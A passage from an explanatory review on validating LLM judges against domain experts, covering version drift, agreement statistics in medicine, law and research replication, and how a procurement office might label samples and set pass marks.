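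Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so it could still assess them but had lost the ability to turn its assessment into a useful score. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in its scores, but the older version's scores still varied much more. A team that read a few of the explanations and checked that the system was running would probably have missed the problem.

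The gap between old and new scores does not seem to come from differences in the versions' knowledge. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same extracted facts about each proposal, the gap barely narrowed.

In a test of a newer commercial pair, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the full set of proposals, and the two versions disagreed on whether a third of the proposals met the cut-off. Adjusting the scores with a small set of reference proposals reduced the disagreement to 19%. On those reference proposals, GPT-5.5 separated good work from bad about as well as GPT-5.4 did, even though the pass mark didn't carry over. This comparison covers only research proposals and doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would rank against other judges on different tasks.

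The effect of an update can also depend on the task. When Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 scored 48 code reviews, the newer version was again more lenient, but it could still tell good reviews from bad ones. A team that checked the update on code reviews would have had no reason to suspect that the newer version could no longer grade research proposals.

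## LLM judges compared with experts in specialist fields

Most benchmarks for LLM judges take their labels from answer keys or from people without specialist training. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to judge advice in their own fields. The dietitians averaged 9.6 years of experience and the psychologists 15.2.

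The researchers wrote 25 instructions per field, on topics such as managing a disease through diet or coping with anxiety. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered them all. For each pair of answers, the experts chose the better one overall, answered two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate, and briefly explained their choices. GPT-4, acting as the judge, then compared the same pairs on the same questions, without a rubric or a reference answer. All three models are now outdated, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

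GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. The researchers also tried an "expert persona" prompt, which told GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist.

| Question | Dietetics, plain prompt | Dietetics, persona | Mental health, plain prompt | Mental health, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
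| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational value | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Each field had 25 instructions, so the persona's gain of 4 percentage points amounts to one instruction. The 95% interval for the 64% runs from about 44% to 80%, which includes the dietitians' own 75%. The other rows have even less data, because the 50 narrower questions are split across five categories, with about ten in each. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 matched the psychologists better than the dietitians on accuracy because dietetics is full of fads and conflicting advice. That may be true, but the difference is about three questions.

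### What the experts and GPT-4 gave as reasons

The experts looked for advice that could hurt someone. One dietitian objected to an answer that didn't stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for a person with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell readers what condition they probably had. GPT-4's explanations often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers instead.

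GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The experts preferred short, plain answers, and one psychologist pointed out that too much information could cause needless worry in a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts and GPT-4 did share some preferences, such as for answers that referred the reader to a professional.

GPT-4's explanations are weak evidence of why it chose as it did. The researchers took its choice from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, then asked it to justify that choice in two or three sentences. Its explanation may have left out whatever drove the choice, so it may have recognised a harm it didn't mention.

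In a follow-up, ten lay people per field chose between the same answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that training on lay people's preferences shaped GPT-4's choices. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between GPT-4's agreement with lay people and its agreement with experts. But that difference amounts to only four or five instructions in each field, too few for such a small p-value unless the test treated repeated ratings of the same instruction as independent.

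### Thirty sets of legal extracts

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They then used two automatic methods to extract the passages behind each prediction, called rationales, and tested whether one lawyer would find them convincing. The task has no obvious counterpart in chatbot benchmarks.

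The test covered ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on the right to private and family life. A lawyer, Expert A, also extracted passages by hand, which made 30 sets in all. Another lawyer, Expert B, saw only the extracts and decided whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

Three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B) then judged the same sets twice, once without examples (zero-shot) and once with Expert B's verdicts on the four other cases about the same right (few-shot). The table gives kappa with Expert B and its 95% interval.

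| Judge | Sufficient, zero-shot | Sufficient, few-shot | Supportive, zero-shot | Supportive, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Mixtral | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) |
| Gemma | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) |

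Thirty sets are too few to rank the judges or to tell whether examples help. Llama's kappa of 0.40 is compatible with a judge barely better than chance and with quite a good one. The three sets from each case also share the same facts, so the 30 sets carry less information than 30 unrelated ones would. Still, no interval extends above 0.71, so none of these judges is likely to agree with Expert B almost perfectly. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones might do much better.

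The prompt makes the disagreement harder to interpret. Expert B decided whether the extracts supported the existence of a violation, but the prompt asked the models whether the extracts connected the legal article to the facts of the case. Extracts can make that connection even if the state did nothing wrong. The prompt also forbade the models to use outside legal knowledge, so low agreement can't show that they lacked it.

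Agreement between lawyers on the 30 sets is unknown because only Expert B judged them. In an earlier exercise, several experts labelled single extracts from five other cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, was 0.73 for one extraction method and 0.53 for the other. A team of four lawyers had needed several rounds of discussion over twelve pilot decisions to settle what "supports" should mean, while the zero-shot models received a few lines of definition.

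### One narrow question at a time

With a detailed rubric, the judge has to do much less of this interpretation. The procurement office could ask whether a tender summary states that bidders need a turnover of €2 million in each of the last three years, instead of asking whether the summary is good. A lawyer would already have decided that this fact matters and how many points it is worth, so the judge would only have to find the statement and compare it with the criterion. But the rubric misses errors nobody anticipated, so a summary could meet every criterion and still include an invented deposit requirement.

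HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies this method to medicine. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. An answer might earn 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 judges whether the answer meets each criterion, using a separate query for each.

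To validate the grader, OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison in *Does the Citation Matter?* on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. When the two labels are equally common and mistakes fall evenly on both, a macro F1 of 0.70 corresponds to 70% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.40.

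Agnoli and colleagues relied on this validation when they used the grader on the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The physicians' grades cover 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations. But about 85% of the criteria used on the overviews each apply to only one conversation, and the validation didn't test the grader on those. The overviews also come from a different system than the answers the physicians had graded.

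For another measurement, Agnoli and colleagues used a small classifier to decide whether cited pages supported the overviews' statements, and checked it against human verdicts on 100 of those statements. Correcting for the classifier's errors raised the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%. The rubric scores were not corrected this way, so an error of similar size could have gone unnoticed.

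### Checking replications of research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the grading into 8,316 pass/fail items across the 20 papers, each small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes. The LLM judge sees the paper, one item and the relevant files from the attempt.

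JudgeEval tests LLM judges on five replication attempts that people had graded item by item. The table gives F1 scores for all items together and for each type of item.

| Judge | All items | Code implements a requirement | Code ran as required | Results match the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
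| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

These judges are also old now, but the differences between columns are still informative. A judge checking results mostly compares reported outcomes with a stated finding, while a judge checking code has to work out whether it implements a method. A cheaper version of the benchmark uses only the code items, so the relevant figure for o3-mini there is 0.72, not the overall 0.83.

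Starace and colleagues treat the human grades as the correct answers, which gives human graders a perfect score by definition. This means the judge's 0.83 can't be meaningfully compared with a human score, as it can for HealthBench. They estimate that grading an attempt costs $66 with o3-mini and about $1,200 with a human expert, so an LLM judge could be worth using even if it is clearly less accurate.

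They also tried merging rubric items, so that the judge gave each whole branch one score between 0 and 1. This made grading one attempt ten times cheaper and only slightly less accurate, but the results elsewhere were unsatisfactory. They note that merging makes the task harder because the judge has to assess several requirements at once.

### Newer judges in medicine

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found 7 studies of medical LLM judges from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The newer studies include judges much stronger than GPT-4, but their results depend heavily on the task.

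*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. On one set of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On another set, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. Weighted kappa showed a similar pattern. No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. A team that had validated Claude only on the first set would have greatly overestimated its agreement with physicians on the second, although both sets are in medicine. The study found no systematic sign that the strongest judges favoured their own models' answers.

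*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had frontier models judge, without examples, the same pairs of answers that medical specialists had compared. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best, but ranked the others differently and reported larger gaps between tools. Even when the study combined several judges, their average correlation with the specialists was close to zero (−0.067). Agreement on the best tool was therefore poor evidence of agreement on the other tools. In *SciEx*, a much older judge ranked exam candidates well, but those candidates differed widely in ability.

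Results were very different for narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from other models' answers, found where a diagnosis appeared in a list, and decided whether a model had echoed a clinician. An experienced clinician checked the output, and F1 was at least 0.97 on every task. These tasks resemble the extraction tests GPT-4o passed in the Polish exam study, so the high scores don't show that GPT-5.1 could judge whether a diagnosis was sensible.

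The table orders the comparisons roughly from the broadest question to the narrowest. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | What the judge assessed | What it had to go on | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | Dietary and mental health advice | Two answers | 64% and 60% | 75% and 72% |
| Namazov and colleagues | Legal extracts | The legal article and short definitions | Kappa −0.23 to 0.40 | – |
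| HealthBench, from Agnoli and colleagues | Answers about health | One pass/fail criterion | F1 0.71 | F1 0.68 |
| Starace and colleagues | Replications of research | One pass/fail item and the paper | F1 0.83 (o3-mini) | – |
| *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* | Facts about medical answers | A specific extraction task | F1 at least 0.97 | – |

Agreement seems to rise as the question narrows, but the models, fields and measures also differ between rows, so the table can't show how much of the rise is due to the rubrics. JUDGE-BENCH had already found large differences in agreement between tasks with the same judge. A fair test would have one judge assess the same outputs with and without a rubric.

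### When the experts disagree

A common claim for a judge is that it agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose two experts label every item pass or fail and disagree on a share $d$ of them. On those items, the judge always agrees with exactly one of the two. If it gives the experts' shared verdict on a fraction $x$ of the other items, its average agreement with a single expert is

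$$(1-d)\,x + \frac{d}{2}$$

Suppose the experts agree on 78 of 100 items, so $d = 0.22$. A judge with $x = 0.86$ also reaches 78% agreement with the experts, but it contradicts both of them on 11 of the 78 items they agreed on. Its overall agreement is still 78% because it agrees with one expert on each of the 22 items where they split. If the 11 items include dangerous advice, the matching percentages don't show that the judge is safe to use.

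*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and concludes that this disagreement sets a ceiling on performance. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) also describes a ceiling, because models agree with physicians on complex reasoning tasks about as much as physicians agree with each other.

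A judge's average agreement with two experts can exceed the rate at which the experts agree with each other, up to a ceiling of $1 - d/2$, or 89% in the example. A judge would reach that ceiling by always giving the experts' shared verdict when they agree ($x = 1$). A judge at 78% therefore still has room to improve, and reporting agreement separately for the items on which the experts agreed would show how much.

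Experts may also differ in how strict they are, so the assessment of an LLM judge depends on which expert it is compared with. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and the study's author labelled 50 answers as appropriate or not, without seeing the judges' verdicts. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Adding more judges with the same leniency can't correct it.

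LLM judges sometimes agree with a group of experts more closely than a second group of experts does. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored diagnoses, which a second human panel and a group of LLM judges then rescored. On clinical reasoning, the judges' scores correlated at 0.66 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.44 for the second panel. On safety, the correlations were 0.52 for the judges and 0.50 for the second panel. The second panel's figures are much less certain because it scored only 30 cases, while the judges scored 300.

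### Missing knowledge or different priorities

When an LLM judge contradicts every expert, disagreement among the experts can't explain the difference. The judge may lack a fact, which a reference answer can supply. Or it may have the fact but give it less weight than the experts do, in which case a rubric can specify how much the fact should count.

The comments in the dietetics and mental health study suggest both problems. Overlooking the risk of a ketogenic diet looks like missing knowledge, and preferring the longer explanation looks like a different priority. Either could explain GPT-4's closer agreement with lay people, who know less than dietitians and may also want different things from an answer. The study didn't give GPT-4 the missing facts and ask it to choose again, which would have helped to distinguish the two problems.

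Two of the earlier studies come closer to showing whether an LLM judge disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge or because it weighs errors differently. In the finance study, giving GPT-4o a correct reference answer greatly improved its verdicts on questions it had answered incorrectly itself, which suggests that it lacked knowledge. In the Polish exam study, GPT-4o had the correct legal findings but still called a decisive error minor, so the problem there seems to be how it weighed the error.

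HealthBench and PaperBench provide less evidence about priorities because their rubrics set most of them in advance. When GPT-4.1 and a physician disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, one of them may have misread the answer, or they may differ on how much it must include to meet the criterion. The agreement figures don't separate these cases. In the legal study, the cause of disagreement is unclear because of the ban on outside knowledge and the mismatch in what "supports" meant.

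The procurement office could run the missing test itself. When its judge passes a summary that a lawyer would fail, the office should first ask another lawyer to read the summary, in case the two lawyers disagree. It can then add the relevant rule to the prompt and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, the judge probably lacked the rule or hadn't applied it. If the judge identifies the error but still passes the summary, the office needs a criterion that makes the error disqualifying.

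## Validating a judge on a sample from the new domain

LLM judges agree closely with people in some studies and poorly in others, and the reasons for the difference are often unknown. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, conclude that a team has to compare its judge's judgements with people's again for every new model, task or domain. They add that this brings back the cost the judge was meant to save.

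For the procurement office, a local validation would go like this.

1. Write down the decision that the verdicts will inform. The office might use the judge to hold back individual summaries, or only to estimate what share of them is correct.
2. Draw summaries at random from the system that will write them in use, covering every kind of notice the office publishes.
3. Have procurement lawyers label the summaries against a written standard, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
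4. Use one part of the labelled sample to write and adjust the judge's prompt, then fix the prompt, model and settings.
5. Choose a pass mark, then run the judge on the other part.
6. Report sensitivity and specificity, both overall and for each kind of notice.

A judge can be good enough for one use and not for another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) therefore test a judge separately for each of the two uses in step 1 in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. To test it as a filter, they count how often it makes the same decision as people. To test its estimate of a share, they subtract the people's figure from the judge's. Suppose that, out of 100 summaries, a judge fails 10 good ones and passes 10 bad ones. Its estimate of the share of good summaries is right because the errors cancel, but it has made 20 wrong decisions about what to publish.

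Splitting the sample matters because a prompt can score well on a set of examples by luck. If ten prompts are each right 80% of the time in the long run and make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 86% on 100 summaries. Real prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the test result, it needs newly labelled summaries for the next test.

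### How many outputs to label

If a judge agrees with the lawyers on a share $p$ of $n$ summaries, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. At 85% agreement, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way with 100 labeled summaries and about 3.5 with 400.

Specificity is harder to measure because only the bad outputs count towards it. If 20 of the 100 summaries are bad and the judge correctly fails 16 of them, its specificity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The table shows how many labels the office would need if it drew summaries at random and one in ten was bad.

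| Summaries labelled | Bad summaries among them | Margin around a specificity of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 17.5 points |
| 500 | 50 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 5.5 points |

Few offices can pay a lawyer to read 1,000 summaries, so it makes sense to oversample bad ones. Nobody knows in advance which ones are bad, so the obvious shortcut is to label more of the summaries that the judge marked as failing. If the team forgets to adjust for this oversampling, its estimate of the judge's accuracy can be badly wrong.

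Suppose the judge has passed 1,800 summaries and failed 200, and a lawyer labels 100 from each group. The lawyer finds 5 bad summaries among those the judge passed and 60 among those it failed. In this sample, the judge caught 60 of 65 bad summaries, or 92%. That overstates the share it caught in the full batch, because the sample includes half of the failed summaries but only one in 18 of the passed ones. The full batch has about 90 bad summaries among the passed ones (5% of 1,800) and 120 among the failed ones (60% of 200). The judge therefore caught about 120 of 210, a specificity of 57%.

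That estimate depends heavily on the five bad summaries the judge passed. The true rate of bad summaries in that group could be from about 2% to 11%, which puts specificity between roughly 37% and 75%. So the office should label mostly summaries the judge passed, even though the lawyer will find few errors there. It can find more of them by picking summaries with a warning sign that doesn't depend on the judge, such as questions from confused bidders or a second model's verdict. It still has to label some summaries that lack the sign and weight each group by its true size.

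All these margins assume that each summary comes from a different notice. If several systems summarise the same notice, a difficult one can cause several mistakes at once. With $m$ summaries per notice and a correlation of $r$ between the judge's mistakes on the same notice, $n$ summaries carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

separate ones. With four summaries per notice and a correlation of 0.3, 100 summaries are worth about 53. All summaries of a notice should also go into the same part of the sample, because otherwise the office would test its prompt on notices it had used to write it.

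### Setting a pass mark

The office can derive a pass mark for the judge from the decision it has to make. Suppose one summary in ten is bad, the judge passes 95% of the good ones, and the office will accept at most 2% bad summaries among those it publishes. The judge then needs a specificity of at least 83%, meaning it must catch at least 83% of the bad summaries. In a test with 100 bad summaries, it would need to catch about 90 for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach that figure.

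Published pass marks are more often based on how well people agree with one another. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.801 between their three annotators. They then compared each judge with the annotators using

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the annotators, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the annotators. They called a judge "human-like" if its $z$ was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was higher. Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

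This pass mark is less reliable than it looks. Three annotators form only three pairs, so $\sigma$ is the spread of three numbers. If all three pairs happened to agree to nearly the same degree, $\sigma$ would be tiny and small differences in kappa would decide which judges were human-like. The judges also seem to have faced a standard lower than 0.801. The small open model gpt-oss-20b counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.765, and the published scores imply a human mean of about 0.78. Only five of the 20 highest-ranked judges reached 0.801. Between 18 and 33 judges passed, depending on the cut-off for $z$.

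Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether the judge is a reasonable alternative to recruiting another annotator. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and compares that person and the judge, item by item, to see which agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person does. The judge beats that person if a t-test supports

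$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

The size of the allowance $\varepsilon$ can change the result. Suppose the judge and a lawyer tie on 80 of 100 summaries, the judge does better on 8, and the lawyer does better on 12. Then $\rho_f$ is 0.88 and $\rho_h$ is 0.92. The judge beats the lawyer if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, but not if it is 0.1.

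Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The test is therefore most lenient in fields that need experts, where mistakes may be most serious. For high-stakes fields, however, they suggest requiring the judge to beat more than half of the annotators.

When errors are rare, the test can pass a useless judge. Suppose three lawyers agree on all 100 summaries and fail 10 of them. A judge that passes every summary ties with each lawyer on 90 and loses on 10, so the gap between $\rho_h$ and $\rho_f$ is only 0.10. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, this judge beats all three lawyers, so requiring it to beat more of them wouldn't help. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels, and a team looking for rare errors should use it or set a separate pass mark for specificity.

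They tried the test on ten datasets with six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, possibly in part because each annotator had labelled only 82 items on average. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on aspects of colour but struggled with aspects of shape. The procurement office's judge could likewise pass on deadlines and fail on bidding conditions.

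Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. This would suit an office whose lawyers each label a few summaries when they have time. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha, the relative of kappa for more than two raters. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and computes alpha again. If $R_h$ is alpha for the human labels and $R_m$ is alpha for the mixed ones, the judge passes when the repeated draws support, at the 5% significance level,

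$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

If the lawyers' alpha is 0.60, for example, the judge must not lower it below 0.56. The judge that passes everything would fail this test because it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47 in the earlier example.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The figure rises to 47% if each judge is scored with the prompting method that worked best for it on that dataset. But this means choosing the method after seeing the results, a mistake that splitting the sample prevents. With any single method, judges passed in at most about 41% of cases.

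Even by the more generous count, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. No judge passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human labels had an alpha of 0.90, so human disagreement can't explain that failure.

In simulations with known right answers, 100 items were enough for the test to accept 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human annotators, while it accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. Tasks with only two labels, such as pass and fail, need more items. Passing the test also means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other. Judges that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

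These three methods all compare the judge with typical annotators. If typical annotators miss a dangerous error, a judge that also misses it can still pass. The office therefore also needs the pass mark it derived from its own decision.

### When more than one label is defensible

Suppose a summary leaves out an optional site visit. A lawyer might find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable but have to choose one. If the LLM judge chooses the other, the usual calculation counts that as an error.

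Guerdan and colleagues describe how such labels arise with the equation

$$O_i = F_i\,(E_i\,\theta_i^*)$$

For item $i$, $\theta_i^*$ is how often careful raters would consider only "pass" reasonable, only "fail" reasonable, or both reasonable. $E_i$ adds errors from inattention, and $F_i$ describes how raters pick one label when they find both reasonable. $O_i$ is the resulting mix of single labels the team collects.

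The lawyers and the judge might all accept either label for each of 100 summaries. If the lawyers choose "fail" 80% of the time, the judge chooses "pass" 80% of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on only 32% of the summaries. A team would reject the judge even though it and the lawyers have no real disagreement. Conversely, a judge that happens to share the lawyers' habit of choosing "fail" could look better than one that is more accurate on the clear cases.

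Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether texts were toxic. The judge selected using the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected using a method that allowed for more than one reasonable label per text. This result comes from one dataset, and people often disagree about toxicity, so the gap could be much smaller for tender summaries.

The office has to solve this problem when the lawyers label the summaries, because it can't recover what they thought from single forced choices. It could let them tick every label they find reasonable, or add a "maybe" option for cases where both labels are reasonable. It could then calculate sensitivity and specificity on the clear cases and accept either verdict from the judge on the others.

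This doesn't settle cases where one lawyer firmly says "pass" and another firmly says "fail". In those cases, the office has to decide whose standard applies before it can say whether the LLM judge is right.

### Separate results for each domain

A judge can agree closely with experts on a mixed sample even if it can't tell good outputs from bad ones within any part of it. Suppose the lawyers rate 95 of 100 summaries of supply contracts as good, but only 5 of 100 summaries of building contracts. A judge that passes every supply summary and fails every building summary agrees with the lawyers 95% of the time and has an overall kappa of 0.90, but its kappa within each type of contract is zero.

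Teams that use LLM judges in multilingual work often skip these separate checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges on several languages or on languages with little data. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or known correct labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not evaluate it directly.

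Among those eight, Boughorbel and Hawasly translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement with people in English. Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on its multilingual abilities. Thakur and colleagues compared systems in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yorùbá, and treated GPT-4o's choices as correct. Mendonca and colleagues did compare their judge with human ratings, but only in English, although they built it for five languages.

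The papers that reported results separately for each language suggest that pooling them is risky because it can hide differences between languages. Watts and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers in ten Indian languages. Its average kappa with people was 0.31, and agreement was especially low for Bengali and Odia. Cruz Blandón and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the best judge for English, while a Qwen model was slightly better for German, Spanish and French.

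In a reviewed paper close to the procurement office's problem, Rolshoven and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's ratings of court decision summaries with lawyers' ratings. The correlation was low even for aspects that are easy to check, such as which articles the summary cites (0.27 to 0.30), and was only 0.07 for subjective ones such as clarity.

The review covers papers from one archive up to November 2025, and most of them used judges that are now old. Newer models may well improve on the individual scores, so the pattern of skipped checks is stronger evidence. The review recommends validating the judge in each target language, recording who the human raters were and what they knew, and using conventional metrics where they work equally well. It also provides a checklist for authors and reviewers.

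Reporting results separately for each type of notice takes more labeling, because each type needs its own bad outputs. If the office can't collect 100 bad outputs for each of the five types, it should still report the five specificities with their wide margins of error. A type with clearly lower specificity needs more labels or a human reader.

### A protocol that never requires local data

*Reliability without Validity*, the study of 21 judges on three benchmarks, proposes a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for use before a team deploys a judge:

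1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with stored responses switched off, and measure how consistent it is.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If its consistency is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

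A team could complete all five steps without looking at any output from its own domain. A judge that did well on MT-Bench and JudgeBench would satisfy step 4, though neither benchmark contains tender summaries. Adding a third general benchmark wouldn't fix this. The study's limitations section includes a warning against extrapolating its findings to multilingual or multimodal judging, and the same caution should apply to specialist fields.

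The protocol also doesn't set a minimum kappa or require sensitivity and specificity. Steps 2 and 5 only apply to judges that compare two answers, so they wouldn't help an office whose judge labels one summary at a time. Steps 1 and 3 are useful on a local sample. Step 4 is a reasonable way to choose which judges to try before the office has any labels, as long as the office uses the correctness benchmark for a correctness task.

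### An exception that needs human results anyway

Huidrom and Belz describe one situation in which a team may not need to validate its judge again. Sometimes researchers repeat a human evaluation twice, and one repetition confirms the original result while the other contradicts it. If several LLM judges agree strongly with one another and with only one of the repetitions, Huidrom and Belz think the judges can indicate which repetition to trust, because the pattern of agreement is itself a check on the judges' reliability.

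They tried this on three sets of studies, using groups of open models as judges. One set ranked three systems that write explanations for fact-checks. The judges' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.99 with the original study, but at −0.66 to 0.01 with the repetition that contradicted it. In the set on meeting summaries, the contradictory repetition correlated at about zero with every other evaluation, while the rest correlated with one another at 0.89 or more.

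The correlations for the fact-checking systems are weak evidence because they cover only three systems. With three data points, a correlation of 0.95 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in five. The judges could also agree because they share mistakes, as they did with the maths tutoring dialogues.

A more basic problem is that the original study and one repetition already agreed in all three sets, so siding with the majority of the human studies would have given the same answer without any judges. A better test would use cases where later evidence shows that the majority was wrong.

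Even if the method works, it can't replace local validation for the procurement office. It needs at least two human evaluations of the same systems, and Huidrom and Belz used it to compare whole systems, not to decide whether a particular summary was right.

### Cost, and what to test first

Expert time accounts for nearly all the cost of local validation. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check a summary against its notice, labelling 400 summaries takes one lawyer about 67 hours, or 200 hours in total if three lawyers each label every summary. If each notice and its summary together come to 10,000 tokens, the units of text that models read and providers charge for, the judge has to read 4 million tokens. That would cost about $20 at the April 2026 list price for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*.

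The office can save time by having three lawyers label 100 summaries and one lawyer label the other 300. This takes 100 hours, provides enough shared labels to measure how often the lawyers agree, and still allows the office to measure the judge's errors on all 400 summaries. If the lawyers often disagree on the first 100, the office should clarify its standard before labeling the rest.

The office can also label in stages. If the judge catches only 5 of the first 15 bad summaries in a random sample, its specificity is probably below 60%, and the office can stop there. A good result on the first 15 is not a reason to stop early, because even a judge that catches all of them could have a specificity of about 80%.

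Sub-skill checks and planted errors are a sensible first filter because they take little effort and a bad result is informative. A judge that can't find deadlines in notices, or doesn't react when someone changes "in each of" to "over", isn't worth testing against lawyers' labels. But dropping four judges out of five hardly reduces the lawyers' work, because the same labelled summaries can test every candidate.

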